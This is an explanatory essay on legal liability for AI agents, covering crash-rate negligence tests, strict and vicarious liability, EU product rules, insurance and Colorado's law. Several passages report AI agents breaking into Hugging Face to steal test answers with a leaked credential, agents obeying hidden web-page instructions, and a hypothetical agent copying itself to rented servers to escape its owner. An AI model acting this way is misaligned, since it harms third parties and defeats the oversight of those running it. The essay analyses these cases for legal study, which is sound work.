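At first, the combined rate is 103 crashes divided by 110 million miles, or about 0.94 per million. Fleet B's rate is 0.8, so it passes and its company pays for none of its eight crashes. Later, after most people have switched to fleet A, the combined rate falls to about 0.62. Fleet B now fails, and its company is liable for all eight crashes, although its cars are as safe as before and still safer than human drivers.

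Diamantis regards the rising standard as an advantage because it demands more of AI as the technology improves. He also argues that it gives companies a reason to release every system that makes the public safer overall, and no others. Whether fleet B makes the public safer depends on what its passengers would do without it. If they all moved to fleet A, there would be five crashes instead of eight, but if they went back to driving themselves, there would be ten.

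If there is only one fleet, the combined rate lies between its rate and the human rate, so the fleet passes whenever it is safer than human drivers. Including AI in the comparison therefore makes no difference until there is a second fleet. If one company's fleet did all the driving, its own rate would be the combined rate, and it could never fail. Leaving out its own record would not solve this, since there would be nothing left to compare it with.

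### Testing the method on driverless cars

Driving is a good activity for testing the method because governments already collect data on crashes and mileage. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas.

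| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo would easily pass. The combined rate would have to include other driverless fleets, but humans drive billions of miles in these cities, so those fleets could hardly lower the rate to Waymo's level yet.

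Diamantis's test concerns injuries the system caused, but the figures include every crash in which a Waymo car made contact with something or someone while in traffic, regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark is also partly an estimate. It comes from police reports, adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, but it is not adjusted for the time of day. Still, these problems would change the result only if the true human rate for injury crashes were less than a fifth of the estimate.

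A fleet with a weaker safety record could pass or fail depending on how the court defined the activity. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet with a rate of 3 in both cities would be reasonable in San Francisco and negligent in Phoenix. If the court used one average for both cities, the company could improve its chances by driving more in Phoenix.

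The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo's researchers have compared its collision avoidance with that of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but they cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover. The crash rates therefore do not prove that Waymo meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish a reasonable level of safety, which it assesses separately before releasing its software.

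### What a good average can hide

When Waymo announced these results in September 2026, it estimated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Its crash rate implies that they were still in about 180. Some of these may have been entirely other people's fault, but under Diamantis's test Waymo would not be negligent in any of them, even if its software had made an obvious error.

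Diamantis accepts this consequence. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, an interviewer asked him whether there would be liability if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone. He said there would be none, provided the system caused fewer accidents than the current baseline.

A single slip can make even a careful human driver liable. A rate test would therefore let companies use a good record as an excuse, which tort law does not let people do. Diamantis could reply that his rule is meant to make everybody safer, and that safe fleets injure fewer people than human drivers would have. That is a good reason to allow the cars on the road, but it does not explain why the person they run over should bear the loss.

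Abbott's proposal avoids this result, at least in its first stage. A good average only exempts the supplier from strict liability, and a victim can still win by showing that a careful driver would have seen her and stopped. Rane also thinks the kind of mistake matters, not only the number. People can anticipate and work around familiar errors, such as braking a little late, but they cannot prepare for a car that suddenly treats a pedestrian as a shadow.

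In *The Reasonableness Machine*, Sheppard (2021) warns that people who want to automate legal judgments will be tempted to reduce reasonableness to "Averageness", because an average is easy to compute. Nevada's Supreme Court rejected a similar shortcut in *McCullough v. State* (1983), which Rane discusses. The trial judge had told jurors that proof beyond reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten, and the court reversed the decision because it considered reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative".

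The reasonable person may not need to be replaced. In *The Reasonable Person in the Future*, Jeutner (2024) considers proposals for a reasonable robot and asks how far the existing standard can assess agents that act autonomously. That standard can probably assess mistakes that any careful person would recognise, but it is less useful when a machine has abilities no person has, or fails in a way no person would. Jeutner also discusses proposals to use big data to give everybody a personal standard, which is roughly what Menlove's lawyers argued for.

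The best argument for rates is that people are not very good at judging single acts. Kneer found in *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* that mock jurors' views of whether someone acted reasonably depended on how things turned out, although the law requires jurors to disregard outcomes beyond the person's control. A jury that knows a child died may therefore find fault with driving it would otherwise have accepted. One death has almost no effect on a rate calculated over hundreds of millions of miles.

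### Agents without a common unit of activity

Diamantis's test needs a unit for measuring how much of the activity each actor has done. Driving can be measured in miles, but the work of general-purpose agents has no comparable unit. The same agent may answer an email in a few seconds and then spend a day writing software, and an error in either task could be trivial or ruinous.

The break-ins of 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Anthropic's first review found a break-in in about one of every 23,500 test runs. It is hard to tell whether that is low, because there appears to be no record of how often human security testers break into the wrong company by mistake. It is also unclear how to count the incidents, since the attack on Hugging Face could be one failure or 700, one for each agent that took part. A company could also improve its agent's average by giving it millions of easy tasks.

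A rate is also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. If an agent had never harmed anyone until it shut down a hospital's computers, its earlier record would be a poor reason to call it reasonable. Counting serious injuries separately, as Waymo does, partly solves this problem for cars because there are enough crashes to count, but it would not work for a kind of disaster that had happened only once.

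Despite these problems, the method can still be useful for driving and other repetitive tasks, such as reading medical scans. In the abstract of *Untangling AI Liability*, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm call for different liability rules. Under that approach, a court could use crash rates to judge a driverless taxi but ask whether a careful professional would have done what a hacking agent did.

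### Allowances for immaturity and sudden failure

If courts judged machines as they judge people, developers would probably ask for the allowances the law makes for some people. The American Law Institute's 1934 restatement of tort law, which Rane quotes, exempted "a child or an insane person" from the ordinary standard of care. The next version, in 1965, kept only the exception for children.

Courts hold children to a lower standard of care than adults, except in dangerous adult activities. A developer might argue that a newly released agent is like a child and should be compared only with agents of similar ability and experience, but agents mostly do adults' work. English law makes no allowance even for adults who are still learning. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one after she crashed and injured the man teaching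 her. Children also have to make some of their mistakes among other people as they grow up, whereas a developer can keep a model in isolation until it is ready.

*Reasonableness* (2023) uses an economic model to give a more general reason for making allowances. Two people work towards a goal, and neither knows how hard it is for the other to take care. The best policy is to hold most people to a common standard, which helps them coordinate, but to hold the least able to a lower one. This makes sense for people who can do little about their limitations. It is less convincing for an AI agent, because the developer can improve the agent or give it easier work. The policy also never raises the standard for the most able, which is a difficulty for Abbott and Diamantis, whose standards become stricter as machines improve.

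Sudden illness is a closer analogy for some technical failures. A driver who has a heart attack without warning is not negligent, and a car's processor may fail just as suddenly. But this excuse depends on the lack of warning, and a company that runs many cars has more warning than any individual driver. If a part fails once in a million trips, the company cannot predict which car will be affected, but it can be almost certain that one will. It can install a second processor, or program the car to stop safely when the first one fails.

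An agent that follows a stranger's hidden instructions may also seem to have lost control of itself through no fault of its own, but this would come close to an illness without warning only if nobody had anticipated that kind of attack. Developers have known about prompt injection for years, so they would be in the position of Erma Veith, the Wisconsin driver whose earlier visions had given her warning.

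A test based on crash rates would need no special rule for sudden incapacity, because the human rate already includes drivers who have heart attacks and the machine's rate would include failed processors. A court that judged individual acts would have to decide whether to extend the exception for incapacitated drivers to machines. That exception protects drivers from injustice, but making the manufacturer pay does no injustice to the car. The manufacturer can also insure against rare failures and include the cost in its prices, which a pedestrian cannot do.

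## The view that liability should be strict

Under strict liability, the company behind an AI agent would pay for the harm the agent caused, however careful the company had been and however reasonable the agent's mistake was. A developer could no longer avoid paying by showing that it could not have foreseen the harm, which is the closest thing to an excuse it has under negligence law. Supporters give several reasons why a company should pay even when it has done nothing wrong, and these reasons lead to rules of very different scope.

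### Machines that no one directs

In *Machines Without Principals*, David Vladeck starts with HAL, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Vladeck sees no need to change the law for most machines, because a person or company had a hand in the machine's decisions and can be held liable for them. HAL is different because it defied the people it worked for. When an employee abandons his work for a project of his own, which lawyers call a "frolic", his employer usually isn't liable for what he does during it. Vladeck suggests that HAL had similarly stopped being anyone's agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal.

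His main example of machines that might act without a principal is the driverless car, which was not yet on the market when he wrote. If such a car injures somebody and nobody can find a defect or a careless person, he would still make the companies that created it pay. The victim has done nothing wrong, and the companies can spread the cost among their customers by raising prices. A predictable rule would also save both sides the expense of a lawsuit over fault that may not exist.

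This rule would apply only when ordinary liability fails, so it would fill the responsibility gap and change little else. But if victims can rely on it only after a search for fault has failed, someone still has to pay for that search, and much of the saving in legal costs disappears.

### Answering for an agent as for an employee

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, thinks the law of principals and agents fits AI systems well. She calls AI systems "judgment-proof" because a victim who won a case against one could collect nothing. The victim also cannot protect herself from the system. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, so Lior would make the principal pay even when the principal is not at fault. She also considers comparisons to products, animals, slaves and electronic persons, and finds that in each case a human in control pays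 for something that cannot pay for itself.

An ordinary employer, however, is liable only if the employee has committed a tort. If courts kept that condition, a company could plead its agent's reasonable mistake, even if the company had caused it. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model wrongly tells a user that a mushroom is edible because the developer has given it an unreliable database. The model may have been reasonable to trust its developer, so the developer could escape liability because of its own error. Dropping the condition would solve this problem, but the comparison with employers would then explain only who should pay, not why anybody should pay for an accident in which even the agent had done nothing wrong.

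Employers are also liable only for what employees do in the course of the job. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, an agent buying supplies for a party strikes up an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds him. The user and developer would probably not be liable, because an act usually falls outside the job if the employee did not mean it to serve any of the employer's purposes. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim, because OpenAI's agents attacked it while trying to complete a task OpenAI had set them. OpenAI could reply that it wanted to measure the agents' skill and that stolen answers defeated that purpose. But an employer can be liable even when an employee does authorised work in a forbidden way. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had to pay after its driver blocked a rival's bus, although it had expressly told its drivers not to.

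It is often unclear who the principal is. A developer may supply a model that a hospital deploys and a doctor uses. Ramakrishnan describes a university that takes a copy of a model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the university should be liable for a wrong diagnosis, and that no court would make the original developer pay without some reason to distrust the university. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes a researcher who says it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share the responsibility. The comparison with employment no longer holds at all once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because a copy on a stranger's computer is no longer working for the developer.

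Vicarious liability could also distort a developer's choice of safeguards. Suppose a developer wants to keep criminals from using its model for hacking. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it can check users' identities and give approved users a version that refuses less. Ramakrishnan points out that if the developer is liable for the model's own misjudgements, it has a reason to prefer the first method even where the second prevents more crime.

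He concedes that vicarious liability has one great advantage over negligence, since it could cover purely financial loss. American negligence law generally does not compensate such loss, but an employer can be liable for an employee's fraud. If courts treated an agent's deliberate wrongs the same way, the companies whose systems the agents entered in 2026 might recover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage.

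### Risks that nobody knows how to prevent

The law professor Gabriel Weil would apply strict liability to advanced AI, as the law already does to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In a July 2026 paper, which Ramakrishnan summarises in order to dispute it, Weil argues that negligence law is fundamentally limited because courts ask whether the defendant left out a reasonable precaution. Some AI failures come from behaviour that emerges in training and that current science cannot predict or prevent. In such cases, he says, a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution that the developer left out. The developer still chose to build the system, and strict liability would give it a reason to think harder about that choice.

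Economists make the same argument about driving. A lorry driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier exposes more pedestrians to danger. If he drives carefully, hardly any judge would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route. If he had to pay for every accident, he would take the longer route only if he thought the view was worth the extra risk.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find the decision to release a dangerous system careless in itself. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a woman struck by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played somewhere without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also searched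 for a case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions. He expects that calling the misbehaviour unpredictable or unpreventable would only invite a jury to award punitive damages.

That may be right about a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself, which is the kind of case developers have faced so far. It is less certain to be right about a disaster involving a model that had passed every known test and whose release most experts had approved. A jury might well decide that the developer had acted reasonably, and the victims would then get nothing.

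Existing law on dangerous activities would not give Weil all he wants. The American Law Institute's current restatement requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. A court would therefore still ask whether harm was foreseeable, but from the activity as a whole rather than in the particular accident. The physical harm requirement would exclude data theft. The activity must also be uncommon, and it will become harder to call dangerous models uncommon as more developers build them. Courts have usually refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, because they think the danger comes from how the things are used.

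A legislature could avoid these limits by listing the capabilities that trigger strict liability, but the list would be hard to write. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to belong on it. Ramakrishnan asks whether the list should also include the ability to find flaws in sophisticated software, or in simple software. He argues that the only sensible way to decide is to compare the risks with the benefits, which is what a court does in a negligence case. But the legislature would make the comparison before an accident, so developers would know in advance which of their models the rule covered.

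### Handing care over to a machine

Scholars who think tort law is about wrongs, as Goldberg does, have trouble explaining why a careful person should ever have to pay. In *Just Strict Liability*, Cristina Tilley tries to solve this by identifying a wrong that even a careful person can commit. People avoid hurting one another by noticing who is nearby, guessing what they will do and adjusting at the last moment. Someone who uses a machine or a stick of dynamite instead of acting herself gives up this ability in advance. Tilley considers that a wrong to anyone who gets hurt, even if the decision was sensible and the risk was low.

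On this theory, the rule depends on how much control a person has handed over to the AI. Courts should ask whether the driver was negligent if AI only assists a driver who remains in control of the car, but liability should be strict if the car drives itself. An AI agent acts without anyone approving each step, so Tilley's argument would seem to make liability strict for almost everything that agents do. It would also give companies a reason to employ someone merely to approve each step, and courts would have to decide whether that person was really in control.

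Tilley's argument has an odd result. Waymo's driverless taxis are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but for Tilley the better record does not remove the wrong. A pedestrian might reasonably prefer a machine that brakes in time to a person who could have cared about her but was looking at his phone. Tilley's premise is also less convincing for AI agents than for dynamite, because some of OpenAI's agents noticed that Hugging Face was an outsider that had not agreed to the attack, and refused to take part. She could answer that other agents noticed this and went ahead.

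### Product liability in Europe

Of these routes, only product liability is about to become general law for AI systems. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Under the directive, courts must treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*. A company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand is also liable.

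An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it does not offer the safety a person is entitled to expect. The rule is therefore less strict than the one for tigers, whose keeper is liable for any injury from an attack. If an AI system gives a patient a plausible but wrong diagnosis, the developer can still argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect diagnoses.

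The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that people do not use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. It does not cover lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the position of JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear the losses from AI agents. The directive would not help a client whose agent made a ruinous trade. It would not help Hugging Face either, because Hugging Face is a company, nobody was hurt, and the main model in the attack was still in research and not on the market.

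Strict liability still allows some defences. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* includes one for products that became defective only after the manufacturer had put them on the market. The manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect was caused by something within its control, such as a software update or the lack of one. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers and can change it at any time will therefore rarely be able to use the defence.

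The other important defence covers **development risks**. A manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product came onto the market or while it remained within the manufacturer's control. This is the directive's closest equivalent to a plea of reasonable mistake, but it is considerably narrower than the foreseeability argument in negligence. The defence fails if researchers elsewhere could have found the defect, even if a careful company would have missed it. A developer that still controls its agent also has to keep up with new research after release.

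How much the defence will help AI developers depends on how courts describe the defect. A developer could say that no scientist can predict from a model's billions of numerical settings that it will misbehave in a particular situation. The victim could reply that testers already knew about the general weakness. Testers have known for years, for example, that agents follow instructions hidden in web pages. The victim's description seems more sensible, because a developer can guard against a general weakness without knowing when it will next appear. Member states may exclude the defence, so the same accident could have different results in different countries.

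The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped people suing over somebody's fault, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume in some cases that the fault had caused the system's output. It would not have made liability strict. Its withdrawal matters most for harm that the product directive does not cover.

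The incidents of 2026 have revived the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the gaps it left with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, and noted that some of the recent harm had occurred during testing, before any product was on sale. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that the centrist parties were divided over bringing such rules back. A Green member said, in effect, that safety and innovation are compatible: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The product directive already covers exploding chargers, but an agent that escapes from a laboratory and steals a company's data is a harder case.

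US Senator Josh Hawley also wants AI developers to face product-liability standards, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). But American product liability often depends on what buyers expect, which can leave everyone else unprotected. After a bomber turned fertiliser into an explosive, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the manufacturer because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. A model that helps a hacker may likewise do what its user expects. Ramakrishnan thinks courts could adapt the rules to protect bystanders, but doubts they will do so soon.

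### A worked comparison with negligence

The practical difference between negligence and strict liability is easiest to see in numbers. Judge Learned Hand gave the standard test of care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose and sank. Under this test, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. The expected loss is the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm it would do.

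Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm. The developer can take two precautions, each costing $2 million.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $5m | $5m |
| First only | $2m | 0.4% | $2m | $4m |
| Both | $4m | 0.2% | $1m | $5m |

The first precaution costs $2 million and reduces expected loss by $3 million, so a developer that omits it is negligent. The second also costs $2 million but reduces expected loss by only $1 million, so omitting it is not negligent. A developer that had to pay for all harm would also take only the first precaution, because that gives the lowest total in the last column.

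Strict liability therefore makes this developer no more careful, as long as it can pay and knows the risks. But a 1 in 250 chance of a $500 million disaster remains, which is an expected loss of $2 million. Strict liability places this loss on the developer, while negligence leaves it with the victims, who get nothing because the developer took every precaution worth its cost.

The difference can also determine whether the developer releases the agent at all. Suppose the developer expects to earn $1.5 million from the agent, after paying for the first precaution. It would release the agent under negligence but not under strict liability, where it would expect to lose half a million dollars. Whether that is a good result depends on what the agent is worth to other people.

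| | Nobody else benefits | Others gain $5m |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit before liability | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Benefit to others | $0 | $5m |
| Expected harm | $2m | $2m |
| Net effect of release | Loss of $0.5m | Gain of $4.5m |
| Released under negligence | Yes | Yes |
| Released under strict liability | No | No |

Strict liability stops the release, and negligence allows it. Stopping the release is right if nobody else benefits, but wrong if others gain $5 million.

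Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that general-purpose models usually belong in the last column. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer would have to pay for the theft, but it earns little from the careers of the honest people the model has taught. A model that helps everyone send emails faster also helps the occasional criminal who sends malicious software.

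### Replies to the objection

An old reply is that a business that cannot pay for the harm it does should close. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam engine on the road burned a farmer's hay. The court said that if the profit from a dangerous machine will not cover the damage, the machine is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". This assumes that the owner's profit is a fair measure of what the machine is worth. That assumption is false in the last column of the table, where suppressing the agent would cost the public $4.5 million. Ramakrishnan thinks something like this has happened with vaccines, because liability probably drove some of them off the market before Congress protected their manufacturers.

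Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise the benefits to others. In the example, a grant of slightly more than $500,000 would be enough. The government would need to know only that others gain more than the grant, not that they gain exactly $5 million, so deciding which releases to support looks manageable. But the grant would not address Ramakrishnan's point that the developer would still make its model refuse risky questions.

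Negligence could give the right result in both columns if courts can treat a release as careless in itself, as Ramakrishnan argues against Weil. But the court would have to estimate the same benefits, including what the agent was worth to everyone who used it, after a disaster. Both sides need this estimate, and it is not obvious that a jury would make it better than a government department.

The best reply is to limit strict liability to malfunctions, where an agent does something that neither its user nor its developer wanted. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was of no use to anyone, and making a developer pay for such attacks gives it no reason to withhold useful answers. The developer might still delay or cancel a valuable agent because of the cost of possible malfunctions, but it would not have to pay for every crime that its model made easier. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully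 drawn rule would largely avoid his objection. He would more readily hold a developer liable if its chatbot urged a user to commit suicide than if it gave the heights of nearby bridges to a man who had said, truthfully, that he was a lawyer researching the subject. He still prefers to let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction, partly because of cases in which the developer could never afford to pay.

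### Developers that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so liability beyond that amount gives it no further reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion that might cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns in this table follow from his figures, assuming the developer loses everything if the disaster happens.

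| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to the public | Developer's cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for the public. But under strict liability the developer will choose the basic one, because the developer could never pay for most of the harm that spending more would prevent.

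Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful developer might survive the disaster. Its lawyers could tell its managers that good safety practices may save the company from bankruptcy, which would not be true under strict liability. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer can pay $50 million for it and owe nothing, which is cheaper than $60 million for the basic programme.

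But a court that applied Hand's test would not accept the advanced programme. The comprehensive one costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so leaving it out would be negligent. The developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it would be cheaper to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy, just as under strict liability. On these figures, a negligence rule helps only if the court demands less than it should, or if the managers fear bankruptcy more than its cost to the company would justify. They may well do so, since they would also lose their jobs and reputations.

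Weil has proposed using punitive damages to hold developers liable before a disaster, while they can still afford to pay. If an agent causes minor harm in a way that could easily have led to something far worse, a court would make the developer pay extra for the larger risk it had taken. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, might have done great damage if they had looked for their answers in a hospital's systems instead. Punitive damages would let a court charge their developer for that risk, but the court would have to estimate the harm from a disaster that never happened.

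### Insurance

Insurance could ensure that victims receive at least some of the money, and it could also encourage care. In the worked comparison, assuming one such release a year, a fair annual premium would be $5 million if the developer took no precautions and $2 million if it took the first precaution. If the insurer could check which precautions were taken, the developer would save $3 million in premiums by spending $2 million on the first precaution. If the insurer could not check, it would have to charge the same premium either way, and the developer would have less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance.

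Insurers also need to know roughly how likely a claim is. Ramakrishnan thinks this will be hard to estimate for general-purpose models, because people can misuse or modify them in so many ways. He compares their developers to the company in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), which had made warship parts that were used with other manufacturers' asbestos products. California's Supreme Court refused to hold the company liable for the asbestos, partly because the court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" of every product that might be used with theirs.

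Another difficulty is that many customers may run copies of the same model. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer with a million drivers can predict its costs fairly well. But a flaw in a widely used agent could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Spreading the risk among the model's users would not help much, because they would all need the money at once.

Governments have dealt with uninsurable risks before. In 1957 the US Congress required operators of nuclear power stations to have insurance but capped their liability. The cap made it possible to run the industry, and left taxpayers or victims to bear any losses above it. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the Commission did not adopt the plan.

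### Agents with no identifiable owner

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim still has to find somebody to sue. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California could sue over the Hugging Face attack because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, then asks what would happen with a hypothetical agent called Lucy, started in a laboratory or on a teenager's laptop. Lucy copies itself to a rented server and pays for it from a cryptocurrency wallet that it alone controls. Nobody has yet documented such an agent, but Lopez sees no technical obstacle to one.

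Under Lior's approach, the person in control of an AI system is liable for the harm it causes, but nobody controls Lucy. A legislature could instead make whoever starts an agent liable until it stops running, just as the keeper of a tiger remains liable after the tiger escapes. But the victim would have to trace that person, who might be a teenager with no money.

Tracing may become easier. On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, launched the Agent Name Service as a project. It is meant to let people check who is behind an AI agent, as the domain name system and security certificates do for websites. A register like this works for companies that want others to trust their agents, but an agent trying to avoid its owner would have no reason to register. The system would therefore catch Lucy only if the companies that rent out servers refused unregistered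 agents.

The closest existing model for compensating victims who still have nobody to sue is the treatment of hit-and-run accidents. In Britain, motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by untraced drivers. AI developers or server companies could finance a similar fund. It would compensate Lucy's victims, but the cost would fall on companies that had nothing to do with Lucy, and the person who started the agent would have no more reason to be careful.

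## The view that legislatures should set the duties

A legislature can write down a company's duties in advance, whereas under negligence and strict liability a court usually decides what the company owed only after somebody has been hurt. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea furthest, proposing to impose legal duties on AI agents themselves and to require people to design agents that obey those duties. Ramakrishnan also defends negligence law, and he and his co-authors present the two approaches as complementary.

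### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and would break the law whenever they judged it worth the risk. A henchman would avoid crimes that the police could easily trace to its user, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

Earlier writers mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because models can read statutes and court decisions, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They would start with the most important parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. Their case is strongest for agents that do government work, because immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

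They call an agent with such duties a "legal actor". The law would treat its actions as its own and could judge whether they breached a duty, but the agent would not need any rights. A baby is in the reverse position, with rights and almost no duties. To the objection that an AI system is only a tool, they reply that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. On this view, an agent is not exempt as a three-year-old is, because it can understand a rule and change its behaviour.

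O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the main precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and they firmly reject it as a model. They leave open whether some AI systems deserve legal protection, and accept that people may be tempted to give agents rights once agents become important. Abbott and Sarch worried that punishing machines could create the same temptation.

### How a court would identify a breach

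Many laws apply only to someone who knew or intended something. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could presume an agent knew any information it received during its task, and could infer its intentions from its instructions, training and written reasoning. Research into the internal workings of models may eventually provide evidence too. O'Keefe and colleagues would probably let a court weigh all of this together, much as Diamantis has proposed for judging a company's state of mind.

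They also suggest leaving out the mental state. A legislature could create a parallel set of offences for agents, with each offence marked by an asterisk. An agent would commit "deceptive business practice*" if it made a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected harm to result.

This test would allow some excuses again. If there were an offence of unauthorised access, the OpenAI agent that knew it was using a leaked credential against a third party would probably be in breach, but Claude Mythos 5 could again rely on Anthropic's statement that everything was a simulation. Comparing an agent with a person of the same abilities is also generous to the agent. Menlove's lawyers asked for much the same allowance in the case about his haystack, and the court refused it.

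### Who would answer for the agent

An agent cannot pay damages, so its duties need support from duties on people. O'Keefe and colleagues offer examples for each stage of an agent's life, as options and not as a finished code:

- A developer would have to take reasonable care to make its agent law-following.
- Nobody could knowingly possess an agent that was not law-following, with some exceptions.
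- A deployer would be strictly liable if its agent was not law-following.
- A user would be liable for knowingly using such an agent.

The wording of the duties determines which excuses are available. A developer who took care would not be in breach, and neither would a user who honestly believed that the agent obeyed the law. A deployer could not rely on either care or honest belief.

These duties concern how an agent is disposed to behave, not each of its actions. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that even a law-following agent will sometimes break the law, and they leave open who should be liable when it does. This is the hardest case for a theory of excuses, because a victim can be injured even when everyone has done their job.

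A 2025 Rhode Island bill would settle the matter more simply by making developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if the model's conduct would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime in "an adult human of sound mind". That wording would prevent a developer from pleading its model's immaturity or insanity, although it might still allow a plea of mistake.

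O'Keefe and colleagues do not think liability after the event is enough when the stakes are high, because lawless behaviour can be hard to detect and a company may be unable to pay. They would require agents to pass a test of obedience to the law before a government could deploy them. They are less certain about private companies and consider milder duties, such as disclosing which laws an agent is instructed to follow.

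### Colorado's fault rule

The duties that legislatures have adopted or proposed fall mostly on companies. Colorado's first AI Act included a duty of reasonable care, but the state repealed the Act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) notes that the replacement omits that duty, along with compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

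The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about people's jobs, homes, education, loans, insurance, health care or public benefits. Developers must tell deployers a system's purpose and known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

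Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant because a screening program gives people of her nationality low scores. She cannot sue the landlord for failing to explain the decision, because only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. But she can still sue under the state's existing laws against discrimination, and the court must then divide fault between the landlord and the developer. The developer is liable only if the landlord used the program in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. If the landlord had chosen tenants with a program designed to detect credit card fraud, for example, its developer would not be liable. Neither the landlord nor the developer can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

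The law also provides that using such a system does not "excuse, justify, or provide a defense" to any legal obligation. This is broader than California's AB 316, which bars only the argument that an AI system acted autonomously. But the definitions contain something close to an excuse for mistake. A company that makes a component does not count as a developer if someone builds the component into a covered system without the company's actual knowledge, even if the company was careless in not knowing.

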